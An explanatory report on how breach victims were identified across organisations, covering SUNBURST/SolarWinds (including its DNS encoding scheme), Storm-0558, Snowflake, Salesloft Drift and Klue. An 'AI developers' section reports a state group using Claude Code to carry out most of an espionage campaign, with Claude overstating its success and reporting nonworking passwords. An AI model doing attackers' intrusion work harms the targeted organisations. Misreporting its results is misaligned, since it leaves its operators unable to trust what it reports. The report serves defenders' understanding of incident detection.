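In Operation Cloud Hopper, spies entered clients' networks using accounts belonging to the companies that managed those networks. In 2020 another espionage group instead hid a backdoor in a supplier's software update, which customers installed themselves. The supplier was SolarWinds, a Texas company whose program Orion monitors the devices on a customer's network. The security firm FireEye exposed the backdoor in December 2020 and called it SUNBURST. FireEye later attributed the campaign to APT29, a group that Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence.

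By December the tainted updates had been circulating for almost nine months, and at least three organisations had already noticed something wrong around their copies of Orion.

### The organisations that noticed first

The security firm Volexity fought the group three times at one client, an American think tank that it has never named. According to SecurityWeek, the intruders had gone undetected there for several years. After Volexity removed them, they came back through a flaw in the think tank's email server. Volexity removed them again, but they returned through Orion in June and July 2020, according to Help Net Security's *SolarWinds hackers' capabilities include bypassing MFA*. They also wiped logs and erased traces of their commands. Volexity suspected the Orion server but could not work out how the attackers had used it, so it felt unable to report the matter to SolarWinds, according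 to Vumetric's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails at US Think Tank* (2020).

Two other organisations did report to SolarWinds. Most of what the public knows about the company's response comes from the *Amended Complaint* (2024) filed by the SEC, the US financial regulator, which accused SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, of misleading investors. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 (*SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025), so no trial tested the allegations, but many of them quote the company's own emails and chat messages.

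The first report came from the Justice Department, which had installed a trial copy of Orion in May 2020. (The complaint calls the department "U.S. Government Agency A" but quotes testimony in which Brown names it.) In June the department told SolarWinds that the software was contacting websites for no apparent reason. SolarWinds' engineers traced the traffic to a component called BusinessLayer and saw that it was trying to send out information about the department's network. They missed the backdoor, which FireEye later found in that component.

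The malware's precautions against detection may have been one reason. In *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Pearce (2021) explains that SUNBURST did nothing for at least twelve days after installation. It also stayed inactive on SolarWinds' own network and on any network whose name contained the word "test". An engineer who ran Orion in a laboratory would probably have seen it behave normally.

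In a chat on 18 June, one SolarWinds employee worried that other customers had the same problem without noticing, and a colleague in the security team agreed. Two weeks later Brown thought the attacker either had already been inside the department's network or was studying Orion for use in larger attacks. SolarWinds still scored the incident 0 on a scale from 0 to 3. The company's rules prescribed a 2 for a compromise affecting several customers, and that score would have sent the matter to the chief executive.

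In October a SolarWinds customer that the complaint calls "Cybersecurity Firm B" reported that Orion had contacted a website and downloaded a malicious file. The customer was almost certainly Palo Alto Networks, whose chief executive has confirmed that SUNBURST hit the company. *Finding Targeted SUNBURST Victims with pDNS*, an analysis of DNS records by the Swedish software maker Netresec, also shows the backdoor at Palo Alto in an active phase on 29 September, almost eight weeks after the last such record for any other victim in the data.

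This time, several SolarWinds employees noticed the resemblance to the Justice Department's case. They discussed it in a group chat on 5 November, where one said he would prefer that nobody mention it to the security company. On a call later that day, the customer asked whether SolarWinds had ever seen Orion behave like this. The same employee said it had not, and messaged a colleague during the call: "Well I just lied." His team blamed a patch that the customer had failed to install. The customer wrote back that an unknown vulnerability seemed to be involved and urged SolarWinds to treat the case as an outside attack. SolarWinds scored this incident 0 as well, because it affected a single customer.

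If the complaint is accurate, SolarWinds had already done the matching that cross-victim correlation depends on, but kept the result to itself. HPE had likewise kept its chart of affected customers to itself. If SolarWinds had answered honestly on 5 November, a company full of malware researchers would have learned that the fault lay in Orion, not in its own network, and would have had good reason to take the component apart.

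Volexity's silence is easier to defend because it had a suspicion but no explanation, though the Justice Department had no explanation either when it complained to SolarWinds. If Volexity had also complained, SolarWinds would have received two similar reports within weeks of each other in the summer. SolarWinds' conduct in the autumn makes it doubtful that a second report would have changed much.

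The attackers may have read these exchanges. The SEC alleged that between December 2019 and December 2020 they copied about seven million emails from more than 70 SolarWinds employees, including some in the security group.

### From 8 to 13 December 2020

On 8 December FireEye (2020) announced that a state-sponsored attacker had stolen its red team tools, which its staff use to imitate attackers when testing clients' defences. FireEye had discovered the breach itself, after its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. It released hundreds of countermeasures for detecting the stolen tools and shared them with partners and government agencies. According to DW's *FireEye says it was breached by state-backed hackers* (2020), the company said the attackers had mainly wanted information about its government customers.

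The announcement was of little use to other victims. The countermeasures would reveal an attacker who used FireEye's tools, but the group had broken into the other networks months before it stole those tools, and the announcement did not mention Orion.

Five days later FireEye published *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), which named the product, the altered file and the domain the malware contacted, and came with rules for searching for them. The tainted updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, so customers had no reason to distrust them. FireEye had detected victims in North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and said it had notified all those it knew of.

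SolarWinds acknowledged the tampering the same day, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an emergency directive. Volexity recognised the attacker as the one it had encountered at the think tank. DNSFilter, which handles DNS lookups for its customers, searched its records for the domain, found it in fewer than 30 customer networks and contacted each of those customers.

By 15 December several companies had jointly arranged for the domain to return an address that made SUNBURST shut down. The attackers could no longer activate dormant backdoors, although they kept their access wherever they had already moved to other servers. Infected machines would also stop sending the queries that revealed the infection, so anyone trying to identify which victims the attackers had chosen now needed existing records.

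### How the victims' names got into DNS records

SUNBURST used DNS lookups to carry messages:

1. The malware made up a long name ending in a domain called avsvmcloud and asked for its address. The first part of the name looked random but contained an identifier for the infected machine. In some queries it also contained a piece of the victim's internal domain name, which organisations use to label their own network.
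2. The query travelled from one DNS server to the next until it reached the server responsible for avsvmcloud. The attackers ran that server, so each query told them about a machine with the backdoor.
3. They answered with an IP address, which the malware read as an instruction. Some ranges of addresses told it to stop for good and others to keep waiting. A few put it into a second stage, in which it was ready to take orders.
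4. To a machine in the second stage they could send a CNAME record, a type of DNS reply that redirects one name to another. The malware treated the new name as its command-and-control server, connected to it and began to carry out commands.

This was stealthy, because companies rarely examine their DNS traffic and the malware contacted no control server until the attackers had picked the victim. But some security companies collect and store copies of DNS lookups from networks around the world, a practice known as passive DNS. Their archives contained SUNBURST's queries long before anyone knew what the odd domain names in them meant.

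Reading them turned out to be easy. Prevasio's *Sunburst Backdoor, Part II* (2020), a post by a security firm, works through a query that begins with the string "fivu4vjamve5vfrtn2huov". The first 16 characters are the random-looking part, which leaves "n2huov" as the encoded name. To encode a name, the malware looked up each character in this fixed list and took the one four places to its right:

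r q 3 g s a l t 6 u 1 i y f z o p 5 7 2 d 4 9 b n x 8 c v m k e w h j

To decode it, one moves four places to the left.

| Encoded character | Its place in the list | Four places to the left | Decoded character |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 25 | 21 | d |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | o |
| h | 34 | 30 | m |
| u | 10 | 6 | a |
| o | 16 | 12 | i |
| v | 29 | 25 | n |

The hidden name in this example is "domain". Names with capital letters needed a second method, and the malware split long names over several queries.

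Prevasio ran its decoder on two public collections of queries and produced a list of organisations that seemed to include Intel and the San Francisco Ballet. It warned that some of the queries might have come from researchers testing the malware, and that it had used Google searches to match names to organisations, so some matches could be wrong.

### Which victims the attackers chose

A decoded name showed only that an organisation had probably installed the backdoor. It was more urgent to learn which organisations the attackers had moved to the second stage. FireEye had published six queries that received a CNAME reply, but they contained the machine's identifier rather than the victim's name.

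Securelist's *Sunburst* describes how the security company Kaspersky got round this. The same machine had also sent queries of the other type, which contained both its identifier and part of its name. Kaspersky decoded the identifiers in 1,722 stored DNS records and looked for the ones in FireEye's six queries. Three of the six matched, leading to a US government body and a large American telecommunications company. Kaspersky notified both without publishing their names. It cautioned that the attackers had evidently been interested in the two organisations but might not have gone any further.

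Netresec then discovered that SUNBURST changed a single bit in a machine's DNS queries once the machine entered the second stage. Anyone with stored queries could therefore identify the chosen victims, even without the attackers' replies. Several researchers put their DNS data online, and a Twitter user called VriesHd combined it into a spreadsheet of more than 35,000 of the malware's queries.

Netresec's *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified*, from January 2021, lists the 23 internal domain names that this data placed in the second stage. Netresec marked nine as confirmed, including those of Cisco, the security firms Qualys and Fidelis, and Pima County in Arizona. Others pointed to Chevron and the US Army. Two of the names were Cisco's, so the list covers fewer than 23 organisations.

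Netresec spent the week before publication contacting the targets, either directly or through national computer emergency response teams such as Sweden's CERT-SE. It understood that many of them already knew, even if they had not said so publicly. It does not say how many did not already know, so the number of intrusions discovered through the decoding is unknown. Netresec said it named the targets, which Kaspersky had not done, because lists of victims had been circulating openly for over a month.

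Internal network names can mislead. "nsanet.local", on Netresec's list, has nothing to do with the National Security Agency. Such names seem to have misled the attackers too. One of the first backdoors they moved to the second stage was on "WincoreWindows.local", the network of a West Virginia manufacturer of windows and doors. Four weeks later they chose a machine on a network called "wctc.msft". Netresec infers that they were looking for Microsoft both times.

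The outside archives were valuable because many victims' own records would not have gone back far enough. On 13 December, a company that kept DNS logs for 90 days could look back only to 14 September. In Netresec's data, the second-stage queries for 22 of the 23 names, all except Palo Alto Networks, were made between 14 May and 5 August.

### From 18,000 installations to about 100 victims

The number of organisations shrinks sharply from one step of the attack to the next.

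| Group | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Customers using Orion | About 33,000 | SolarWinds, December 2020 |
| Customers that may have installed a tainted version | Fewer than 18,000 | SolarWinds, December 2020 |
| Backdoors that reached the second stage | About 0.5 percent, or 90 in 18,000 | Netresec's estimate |
| Companies and agencies that the attackers went on to exploit | About 100 | SEC |
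| Second-stage domain names that outsiders decoded | 23 | Netresec |

The first two figures come from a regulatory filing reported by Krebs on Security (2020). The table mixes units, since one organisation could have several backdoors (Pima County had three in the second stage), but the estimates of 90 and 100 agree reasonably well. If they are about right, the decoders found less than a quarter of the victims that mattered. Their data covered only lookups that sensors had happened to record.

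In December 2020, Microsoft said it had identified more than 40 of its customers whom the attackers had singled out for further compromise, and that it was notifying them. Its count probably overlaps with Netresec's, so the two can't be added together.

Searching for SUNBURST could not find every victim. In January 2021 CISA reported that the attackers had also got into networks by other routes, including the abuse of legitimate accounts. It was investigating cases in which someone had misused login tokens in a way characteristic of this group, but where no compromised copy of Orion had been found. An organisation that did not use Orion therefore could not safely conclude from the December warnings that it was unaffected.

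The attackers had tried to prevent evidence found at one victim from exposing others. FireEye's *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* suggests that they used CNAME replies to send victims to different control servers, and in many of the later intrusions they set up separate infrastructure for each victim. But every copy of the program first reported to the same domain, because the attackers had sent it to thousands of organisations and had to sort through the responses. A group that broke into a hundred companies one at a time would not have needed a shared domain, and the DNS archives would have been much less useful against it.

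FireEye found one habit that a victim could search for even where the servers were unique. The attackers often gave a control server the same name as a real machine in the victim's network, to make its connections look familiar. That name leaked into a certificate that anyone scanning the internet could read, so a company could search public scan data for its own machines' names and find an address that didn't belong to it.

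### If FireEye had stayed silent

Someone else might have exposed the campaign without FireEye's report, but there is little reason to expect that this would have happened soon. Palo Alto Networks was already pressing SolarWinds, and each of the hundred or so exploited organisations had some chance of catching the intruder. However, three organisations had noticed suspicious activity between May and October, and two of them had complained to SolarWinds, yet no public warning had followed by December.

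FireEye could also have told SolarWinds in confidence and let it quietly repair Orion. That would have closed the backdoor but left many of the spies in customers' networks, because FireEye found that the spies routinely removed their backdoors once they could log in with legitimate passwords. A customer who installed the repaired version would have had no reason to look further. Kaspersky, Netresec and DNSFilter could not have searched their records, because they would not have known which domain to look for. FireEye could have warned the victims it had found, but it could hardly have written to every Orion user without the news getting out.

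The company had unusual reasons to disclose the breach, because its stolen tools could be used to harm others and its business depends on a reputation for helping victims. A manufacturer or bank that found the same intruder would have seen very little benefit in disclosure, and would have had to consider lawsuits and the effect on its share price. No general federal law required a private company to report an intrusion of this kind.

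Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, addressed that gap before the Senate Intelligence Committee in February 2021. Smith said it was time to impose some form of notification duty on private companies. Mandia wanted firms that respond to breaches to be required to give threat information to the government confidentially, so that a victim could share what it had found before it was ready to face the legal consequences of a public announcement. A confidential report would have reached a government agency sooner than FireEye's announcement did. But to help the other victims, the agency would still have had to pass the domain to the people who held the DNS records.

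## Providers that see many customers, and the warnings they send, 2012 to 2026

After FireEye published a domain to look for, DNSFilter searched its records for SolarWinds victims. Security vendors and cloud companies routinely run such searches, often starting from a clue they found themselves. An analyst notices something odd at one customer, such as a login from an unfamiliar server, and works out which trait marks it as the attacker's. The analyst then searches every other customer's telemetry for that trait, discards matches that have innocent explanations, and notifies the customers whose matches remain.

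A provider can look for breaches across its customers without any victim having to decide to share information, but a customer still has to believe the provider's warning. The provider may have a great deal of data to search. Microsoft (2022), for example, reported analysing "trillions of signals" from its products and services.

### Warnings about state-backed attackers

Google has warned users about government-backed hackers since 2012. Gidwani's *Identifying vulnerabilities and protecting you from phishing* (2020) reports that Google sent almost 40,000 warnings in 2019, nearly 25 percent fewer than the year before. That implies about 53,000 in 2018. The Register's *Google* (2019) reports that the 12,000 warnings sent between July and September 2019 went to people in 149 countries. By the time Google published *Countering threats from Iran* (2021), it had sent more than 50,000 warnings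 that year, largely because it had blocked an unusually big campaign by the Russian group APT28.

Microsoft sends similar notices. In the year to July 2019, it told about 10,000 customers that state attackers had targeted them, and 84 percent of the attacks were on business customers, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Observed Nation-State Attacks Targeting 10,000 of Its Customers* (2019).

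These figures count warnings, not breaches. Over 90 percent of the people Google warned in the third quarter of 2019 had been sent emails meant to steal their passwords (Google's *Protecting users from government-backed hacking and disinformation* (2019)), and many of them presumably never typed one in. Some recipients are only potential targets, according to International Business Times' *Google Sends At Least 50,000 Warnings To Users At Risk*. Microsoft's total likewise covers customers whom attackers had "targeted or compromised", as its vice president Tom Burt put it (quoted in BetaNews' *Microsoft warns thousands that they are victims of state-sponsored hacking*). Neither company's figures separate customers who were only targeted from those who were compromised, so they don't show how many intrusions the warnings revealed.

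A person who gets Google's warning learns that a government may be trying to get into the account, but not whether it has succeeded. The date of the warning also does not show when the attack happened, because Google deliberately sends warnings in batches to everyone who may be at risk. It does this so that attackers cannot work out how it detects them. The delay does little harm if the attack failed, but a successful attacker has longer to read the victim's mail.

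### Storm-0558 and the State Department's extra logs

In June 2023 the US State Department found an intruder in its email. Microsoft, which ran the email service, had missed the intruder, but then found it at 21 other organisations. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

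The intruder was a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558. Google has linked at least one entity associated with Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora.

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a piece of data that the mail server accepts as proof of who the user is. The system signs each token with a secret key, and the server checks the signature. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could sign its own tokens without anybody's password. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the checks meant that tokens signed with it also opened organisations' mailboxes. The group could open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

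The attack left very little for victims to find, because it needed no malware on their computers and the mail server accepted the tokens. But the group could not avoid creating entries in MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. The agency CISA later confirmed this by imitating the attack. Microsoft provided that log only to customers with a premium licence. The State Department had one, but few if any other victims did.

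The department had also written its own rules for spotting unusual access, based on three years of experience. Its security staff noticed an anomaly on 15 June, and on Friday 16 June a rule nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi" set off several alerts. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

### How Microsoft found the other victims

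Microsoft at first assumed that Storm-0558 had stolen passwords or infected devices. It recognised servers that the group used, and told a British organisation on 19 June and the US Commerce Department on 23 June that they were victims too. It did not yet know about the forged tokens, so it probably found these two victims by searching for connections from the group's servers.

On 26 June Microsoft discovered that the 2016 key had signed the intruder's tokens. That signature was a far better trait to search for, because Microsoft had revoked the key and its own systems no longer signed anything with it. Any token with the signature had to be the attacker's. Storm-0558 also kept trying to use the revoked key, which helped Microsoft establish how far the group had got.

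Microsoft counted 22 organisations, including three think tanks and four foreign government bodies. It also counted 503 personal accounts of people connected to those organisations, at least 391 of them in the United States. The group read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

This is about as well as cross-victim correlation can work. One complaint led to the discovery of 21 more affected organisations, the first of which learned of the breach within three days. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that only Microsoft could have identified most of the victims. But these discoveries all depended on one customer that had bought an optional log and hired people to study it.

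The count may also be too low. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for 30 days. Microsoft believes it has the precise number of targeted individuals, but if the group was active before the surviving logs began, the count might leave out mailboxes that the group opened only in that period.

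### Warnings that looked like spam

Microsoft notified people by text message, by email to their recovery addresses and through pop-ups in its authenticator app. Some victims told the FBI they had ignored the messages because they thought they were spam. Congressman Don Bacon received an email urging him to change his password and thought it might be fraudulent. He changed the password without using the link in the email, but learned only a month later, from the FBI, that someone had broken into his account.

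The FBI obtained a list of the affected US accounts from Microsoft on 10 July. When it realised that some people still did not know their accounts were affected, it arranged for someone to notify every account owner it had identified. Britain's NCSC was also concerned that some victims did not know. It slowly worked out who the most sensitive victims were, then briefed them itself.

Microsoft faced legal and contractual limits on what it could tell governments about victims without the victims' consent. Where the group had broken into a government employee's personal account, Microsoft could not at first tell the agency the employee's name, and suggested that the government get a warrant.

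Organisations that believed the warning could do little to check it. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the theft had happened on 21 June, but logs later showed access from 6 June. The department asked for the records so it could make its own assessment. Microsoft gave it some logs and a list of addresses and switched on premium logging, which captured only what happened from then on. Microsoft had never collected the earlier data, because the department did not have the premium licence. For the same reason, the NCSC could not verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity at British victims.

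The Board recommended that cloud providers give all customers logs of access to their business data at no extra charge, and keep those logs for at least six months. It also proposed a warning that phones would display as a system alert, like the "amber alert" for a missing child, so that recipients would not mistake it for phishing.

### When the provider is also the victim

Storm-0558 had used a Microsoft key and exploited a Microsoft flaw, so the company had to admit its own failures whenever it warned a victim. HPE had been in the same position during Cloud Hopper and told its clients as little as it could. Microsoft did much better, notifying victims before it understood the attack and, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, cooperating fully with the board's review.

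Microsoft was less open about the cause. It was reluctant to share data with CISA until it was more certain of what had happened. On 6 September 2023 it said in a blog post that Storm-0558 had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails, after hacking an engineer's account in 2021. Microsoft realised soon afterwards that it had no evidence that any crash dump contained the key, and admitted this to the Board in November. But it told the Board that the errors were "not material", and did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

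The Board rightly disagreed, because a company that believes its provider has found and fixed the cause will see less need to look for further damage. Microsoft was in fact still investigating 46 hypotheses and did not know how or when the group had got the key, or whether it had taken others. The Board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It criticised Microsoft for relying on a customer to discover the theft, and found that other large cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked.

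Outsiders could test only parts of Microsoft's account. The cloud security firm Wiz concluded that the key could have given access to many more kinds of application than Microsoft had indicated. Microsoft said its logs showed that the group had used the key only for email. Other companies did not have those logs, so they could not check this claim.

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed another break-in by Midnight Blizzard, its name for the Russian group that had attacked SolarWinds' customers. The group had read highly sensitive corporate email accounts. In March Microsoft added that the group had also reached source code and internal systems, and said it was contacting customers who had sent it passwords or other secrets in the stolen emails. In April CISA ordered the affected federal agencies to examine their stolen correspondence and change any exposed passwords.

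For these notifications, Microsoft instead had to search its own stolen mail to see whose secrets were in it, because the theft took place on Microsoft's systems and left no trace in the customers' records. A notified customer knew that the attackers might have its password but still had to find out whether they had used it.

### AI developers as observers of attacks

An email provider can spot attacks only on its own customers, but if attackers use a company's AI model, that company can also learn about targets that have never dealt with it. Attackers who use a model to break into networks give it the names of their targets, and it returns the results, so the developer's usage logs can identify the victims.

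Anthropic described such a case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, among them technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the rest, including searching for weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. It also kept notes on what it found at each target.

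Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, gave more detail under oath in December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026)). An automated system flagged the activity within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and people then investigated. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Two weeks is very fast for espionage, where intruders often go unnoticed for months, but the figure covers only attackers that Anthropic caught.

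A model's logs are also unreliable evidence of a break-in. Claude often overstated its success to the attackers and sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Anthropic therefore had to check which intrusions were real, and confirmed only "a handful".

Anthropic wrote that it had notified affected entities "as appropriate". It did not publish how many it notified, whether they included targets the group had failed to breach, or whether any already knew of the attack. The case shows that a developer can identify victims from its logs, but not how many victims first learned of the intruder from its notice.

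The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*) that the company was sharing them privately with organisations that had agreements with it. Organisations without such agreements had no indicators to search for if they suspected the same group.

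Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Attackers | Organisations targeted | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Russian spies, whom Anthropic connects with Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 | Stole mail from at least eight organisations |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two students | About 50 | Entered an education-technology company and a retailer, and took citizens' records from a government agency |
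| One French-speaking political activist | 42 | Got inside at least 14 |
| Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies, in some four days | No count of break-ins |

In another case, criminals who Anthropic suspects are part of the ShinyHunters group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. This is the only one of these hacking cases in which Anthropic reports dealing with victims directly. For the others, it mentions contact only with authorities and industry partners, "where appropriate". Some of those partners may have passed the warning on, but no public record shows whether the 30 or so AI companies heard about the attacks from anyone.

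The criminals who attacked those companies wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt failed and the criminals never got into its own systems. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and outsiders cannot check it against the logs.

### What lies outside a provider's records

Google can find a phishing email in a Gmail account, but not on a mail server that a company runs itself. AI developers are limited in a similar way. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used. If an attacker does the delicate part of the work with another company's model, or with an open model on their own computers, Anthropic will have an incomplete list of targets or none.

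Attackers can also hide behind a provider's legitimate customers. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that a customer's software uses to access a model, so the activity appeared under the key owners' names and was mixed with their normal traffic. A model developer that notices such misuse has another victim to notify, the owner of the stolen key.

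Customers may limit what a provider collects. Security products often upload suspicious files for analysis, and a company may switch that off because the files could contain trade secrets or personal data. Some networks are cut off from the internet, so they send nothing out. The organisations that take these sensible precautions, such as military contractors, are often the ones that spies most want to enter. AI developers have also offered some business customers contracts under which the developer does not keep prompts and answers. Automatic checks can still flag an attack as the requests arrive, but if someone steals such a customer's key, investigators may later have no log to help them identify the targets.

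## Mass campaigns against shared cloud platforms, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft could list Storm-0558's victims in 2023 because the group had to go through Microsoft's mail servers, where its forged tokens stood out. Criminals have since run larger campaigns against the customers of other cloud platforms, and the platforms' records have revealed the victims in much the same way. As in Cloud Hopper, the attackers reached many companies through one supplier, but they took data from the cloud platform itself and often did not need to enter a customer's own network.

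A cloud platform logs each login and request, usually with the account, time, IP address and name of the program that connected. All customers' entries are in the same place and format, so one search can cover every customer. A thief cannot copy data without creating entries, and normally cannot delete them. The search can therefore produce a nearly complete list of victims, provided that something in the entries distinguishes the thief from the real customer.

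### Snowflake, April to June 2024

Companies use Snowflake's cloud databases to store and analyse large amounts of data. In April 2024 criminals whom Mandiant calls UNC5537 began logging in to customers' databases with the customers' own passwords. Infostealers, malware that collects saved passwords from infected computers, had gathered most of these passwords, some as long ago as 2020. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mandiant finds 165 Snowflake customers were targeted in hacking campaign* (2024), the affected customers had not changed the passwords, did not require a second login step and did not restrict where users could connect from.

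Mandiant discovered the campaign after it began investigating stolen records from an unknown database on 19 April. It traced the records to one company's Snowflake account and told the company, which then hired Mandiant. By 14 May, Mandiant had identified several more Snowflake customers that had been breached, according to CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies ‘potentially exposed’ in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says*. Mandiant alerted Snowflake, and the two companies informed law enforcement on 22 May. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Snowflake says it learned of the attacks on 23 May, and that it disclosed them on 30 May. By 10 June, Mandiant and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations.

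The number of known victims rose from several to 165 after Snowflake joined the search. Until then, Mandiant could see only the cases that reached it, as PwC could during Cloud Hopper, but Snowflake had the login records of all its customers.

HC3's *Prevention of Unauthorized Access for Snowflake* (2024), an alert from the US health department's cybersecurity center, lists nearly 300 internet addresses and two connecting programs that Snowflake had found in those records. One program identified itself as "rapeflake", which no ordinary customer would be running. The other was DBeaver Ultimate, a commercial database tool, running on Windows Server 2022. Many administrators use DBeaver legitimately, so a match on it needed more checking.

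Customers could also search for the thieves' behaviour. According to a hunting guide from Mandiant (2024), a thief who doesn't know a database has to look around, and so opens far more tables in a day than the account's real user does. Mandiant advises comparing each account's activity with its own average, because a busy automated account would otherwise hide the thief's activity. This method can catch a thief who connects from a new address. Snowflake keeps the relevant records for a year by default, long enough to cover the whole campaign.

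HC3 also suggested in its alert that a particular software flaw might be involved, but said elsewhere in the alert that no flaw was believed to be responsible. Mandiant traced every case it handled to stolen customer passwords. A hospital that acted on HC3's first suggestion might have installed an update and left the stolen password working.

The 165 organisations are those that may have been exposed. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant said the criminals had got into over 100 customers' accounts, so some organisations that received a notice may have lost nothing.

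Some victims learned of their breaches without the notice. According to AT&T's regulatory filing, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), the company learned on 19 April that someone claimed to have copied its call logs. In the filing, AT&T refers only to a third-party cloud platform, which press reports identified as Snowflake. AT&T started its response immediately, but it believes the theft ran from 14 to 25 April, ending six days after it learned of the claim. The bank Santander announced a breach on 14 May, and Ticketmaster's parent company, Live Nation, noticed unauthorised activity on 20 May, both before Snowflake went public.

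SC Media reports that the criminals demanded between $300,000 and $5 million from up to ten victims. It does not report how many victims first learned of the theft from the demand.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, a chatbot for company websites. According to The Record's *Cloudflare, Zscaler among companies impacted by Salesloft Drift incident*, Salesloft's customers typically connect Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records about their own customers. The connection uses an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one application reach data in another without a password.

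Mandiant later found that an intruder had been in Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, from March to June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems and stole customers' tokens, The Record reports. The intruder used the tokens to copy data out of many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August, according to Google's notice of 26 August, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The intruder then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems.

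A victim would have struggled to spot the theft. Microsoft (2026) found that in such campaigns the thefts often looked exactly like normal traffic between two connected applications and set off none of the usual login alarms. But every stolen token belonged to the same application, Drift, so investigators knew which customers had to be checked and which entries to examine in each customer's logs.

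Neither Google nor the victim with the most detailed account, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), says who first noticed the thefts. Cloudflare reconstructed its own case from logs:

- **9 August:** The thief tested a key for one of Cloudflare's services, and it did not work. Cloudflare suspects that the key may have come from another Drift customer.
- **12 August:** The thief entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen token, from the same internet address as on the 9th.
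- **17 August:** After several days of looking around, the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job.
- **20 August:** Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, and Salesloft posted a notice on its website. Cloudflare did not realise that this concerned it.
- **23 August:** Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare that it was a victim.

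The thief deleted the export job, which removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare's staff could still work out what had happened from the rest of the logs. Larsen and colleagues had seen the thief delete jobs elsewhere, also without affecting the logs.

The thief also reused servers. Both addresses in Cloudflare's logs are among the 20 Google had published a week earlier. The other 18 belong to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, so an innocent person could have used them. A better indicator was the program name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", which appears in both companies' lists. Both companies also list "python-requests/2.32.4", the default name of a common programming tool, which would match many harmless scripts.

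Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. A stolen token does not always give an attacker access to data. The login company Okta, for example, saw someone try and fail to access its Salesforce account with a Drift token.

Salesloft understated the campaign's scope when it initially indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google reported that the thief had also used tokens for an email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Salesforce's logs could not have shown this, because the mail was on Google's servers. Drift connected to several services, and each platform can compile a nearly complete list of victims only for its own.

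Many public disclosures followed, many of them from security companies. Zscaler disclosed its breach over the last weekend of August, and Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks disclosed theirs on 2 September. Most victims of Operation Aurora in 2010, by contrast, had stayed silent. The Drift victims had a practical reason to speak, because their customers had pasted passwords and keys into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its customers' keys in the stolen text, replaced all of them, and urged customers to change any other credentials they had shared. It also published its indicators so that other companies could search for the same attacker.

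These announcements mainly warned indirect victims, the customers of Drift's customers. By 26 August, Google, Salesforce and Salesloft had already notified the companies they knew were affected, and no public account describes a breach being discovered through another victim's announcement.

### Klue, June 2026

Criminals repeated this method against at least two more suppliers. In November 2025 they stole data through applications made by Gainsight, and in June 2026 through Klue, a Canadian company whose software collects information about its customers' competitors. Klue noticed the intruder within a day, but its customers still had to do much of the discovery themselves.

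The attackers called themselves Icarus. They got in with an old credential that Klue had created to test a connection it later abandoned, then added code on 11 June that collected customers' tokens. Klue noticed something odd the next day. By 13 June it had removed the code, switched off the tokens and alerted its customers, but the alert did not identify the affected customers, according to Huntress (2026), a security firm that was one of the victims. By then the attackers had begun querying customers' data, as Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting The Klue Supply Chain Attack In Salesforce Instances* (2026) describes.

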